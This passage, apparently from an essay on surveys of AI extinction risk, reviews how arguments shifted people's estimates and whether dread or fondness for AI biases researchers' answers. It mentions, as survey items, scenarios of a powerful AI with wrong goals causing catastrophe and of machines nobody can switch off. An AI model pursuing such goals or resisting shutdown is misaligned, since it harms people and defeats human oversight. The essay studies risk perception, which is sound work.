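| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Before the event, familiarity had no clear connection with people's estimates. The arguments seem to have most of their effect the first time people hear them. That may apply less to AI researchers, because this audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and started at ten times the researchers' median. People also rated their familiarity only after the talk, so someone whose estimate had just jumped may have decided that she had known little before. Kestin and Soares didn't follow people up, so the rise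 may not have lasted.

Shorter exposure had weaker effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, who were not AI researchers. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one argument for the danger, and estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Chance would produce a gap this large between the people who raised their estimates and those who lowered them roughly one time in fifteen.

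An earlier round, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, had a much clearer result in the opposite direction. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised them.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who designed the polls, included a fake argument as a control. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a great deal to music. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This suggests much of the change in estimates was noise. The rankings are also unreliable, with only about 45 people for each argument.

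The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the post suggested that the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, and that people moved towards that figure. The median estimate in the polls was 11%, so moving towards 5% would mean moving down. If the reader is right, the result is a small example of people borrowing their estimates from others.

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the only test on AI experts. Participants rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: a vivid account of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a warning by Russell, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. One participant complained of "the usual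 dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect.

### Whether expecting both answers the charge of bias

Critics say that fear inflates estimates of catastrophe. People tend to overrate hazards that they dread and know little about, and extinction by a machine that doesn't yet exist is both dreadful and unfamiliar. Asking for an estimate may inflate it further. Dietterich argued in Scientific American that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

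The affect heuristic itself offers the best defence against the claim that a general dislike of AI produced the researchers' estimates. If dislike were raising their estimates of catastrophe, it should also be lowering their estimates of benefit. But in 2023, researchers on average gave "extremely good" outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, more than twice as much probability as "extremely bad" ones.

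It is harder to rule out that dislike raised researchers' estimates of extreme harm a little. Nobody knows what they would have answered without any feelings about AI, so we can't tell whether dislike has also lowered their hopes. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability given to an "extremely good" outcome halved, while the share of respondents giving an "extremely bad" outcome at least 50% tripled. Growing dislike could explain both changes, but so could a sober reassessment. From 2022 to 2023, fears eased and the median for "extremely good" didn't change, which fits neither explanation well.

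A frightening story could also raise the estimate of catastrophe without making anyone dislike AI. A researcher who loves her work might picture a machine that nobody can switch off whenever she reads the word "extinction", and so rate extinction as likelier than it is. Her hopes for AI would not change, so her answers would still show that she expects both extreme benefits and extreme harms. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, describes a similar error, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. The higher median for extinction through loss of control looks like the same error.

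But the direct evidence for this reply is thin. Aschenbrenner's scenario changed experts' minds no more than a news article did. In the polls by AI Impacts, arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to film plots. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked only seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern. Researchers carried away by their imaginations would probably have ranked it higher.

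Unfamiliarity is no better an explanation. If it made the danger seem larger, the researchers who had thought least about the subject should have given the highest figures, but they gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment while the others gave 9%. The Harvard newcomers are the exception, but they had just spent an hour hearing the case for alarm. A simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would estimate the chances of both extremes, read a frightening scenario that didn't mention benefits, and estimate both again. Their figure for flourishing should fall if the scenario made them dislike AI, stay the same if it only made the harm more vivid, and rise if it strengthened their belief in AI's power.

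The remaining reply is that researchers' fondness for their field makes their estimates of catastrophe too low. Yudkowsky's chapter on biases includes the affect heuristic, which can mislead in either direction. Kestin and Soares note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers. In the AI Impacts polls, the median estimate of catastrophe was 11% among the public and 5% among researchers, which is consistent with this reply. But researchers may also give the lower figure because they know more, and the two groups answered differently worded questions.

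This reply has the most support because there is independent evidence for both of its premises. Brauner and colleagues found the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit among AI experts as well as the public, and most researchers think well of AI. So anyone who cites the affect heuristic to dismiss the researchers' estimates has to accept that it would have lowered most researchers' estimates of catastrophe. A vivid story could raise the same person's estimate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.
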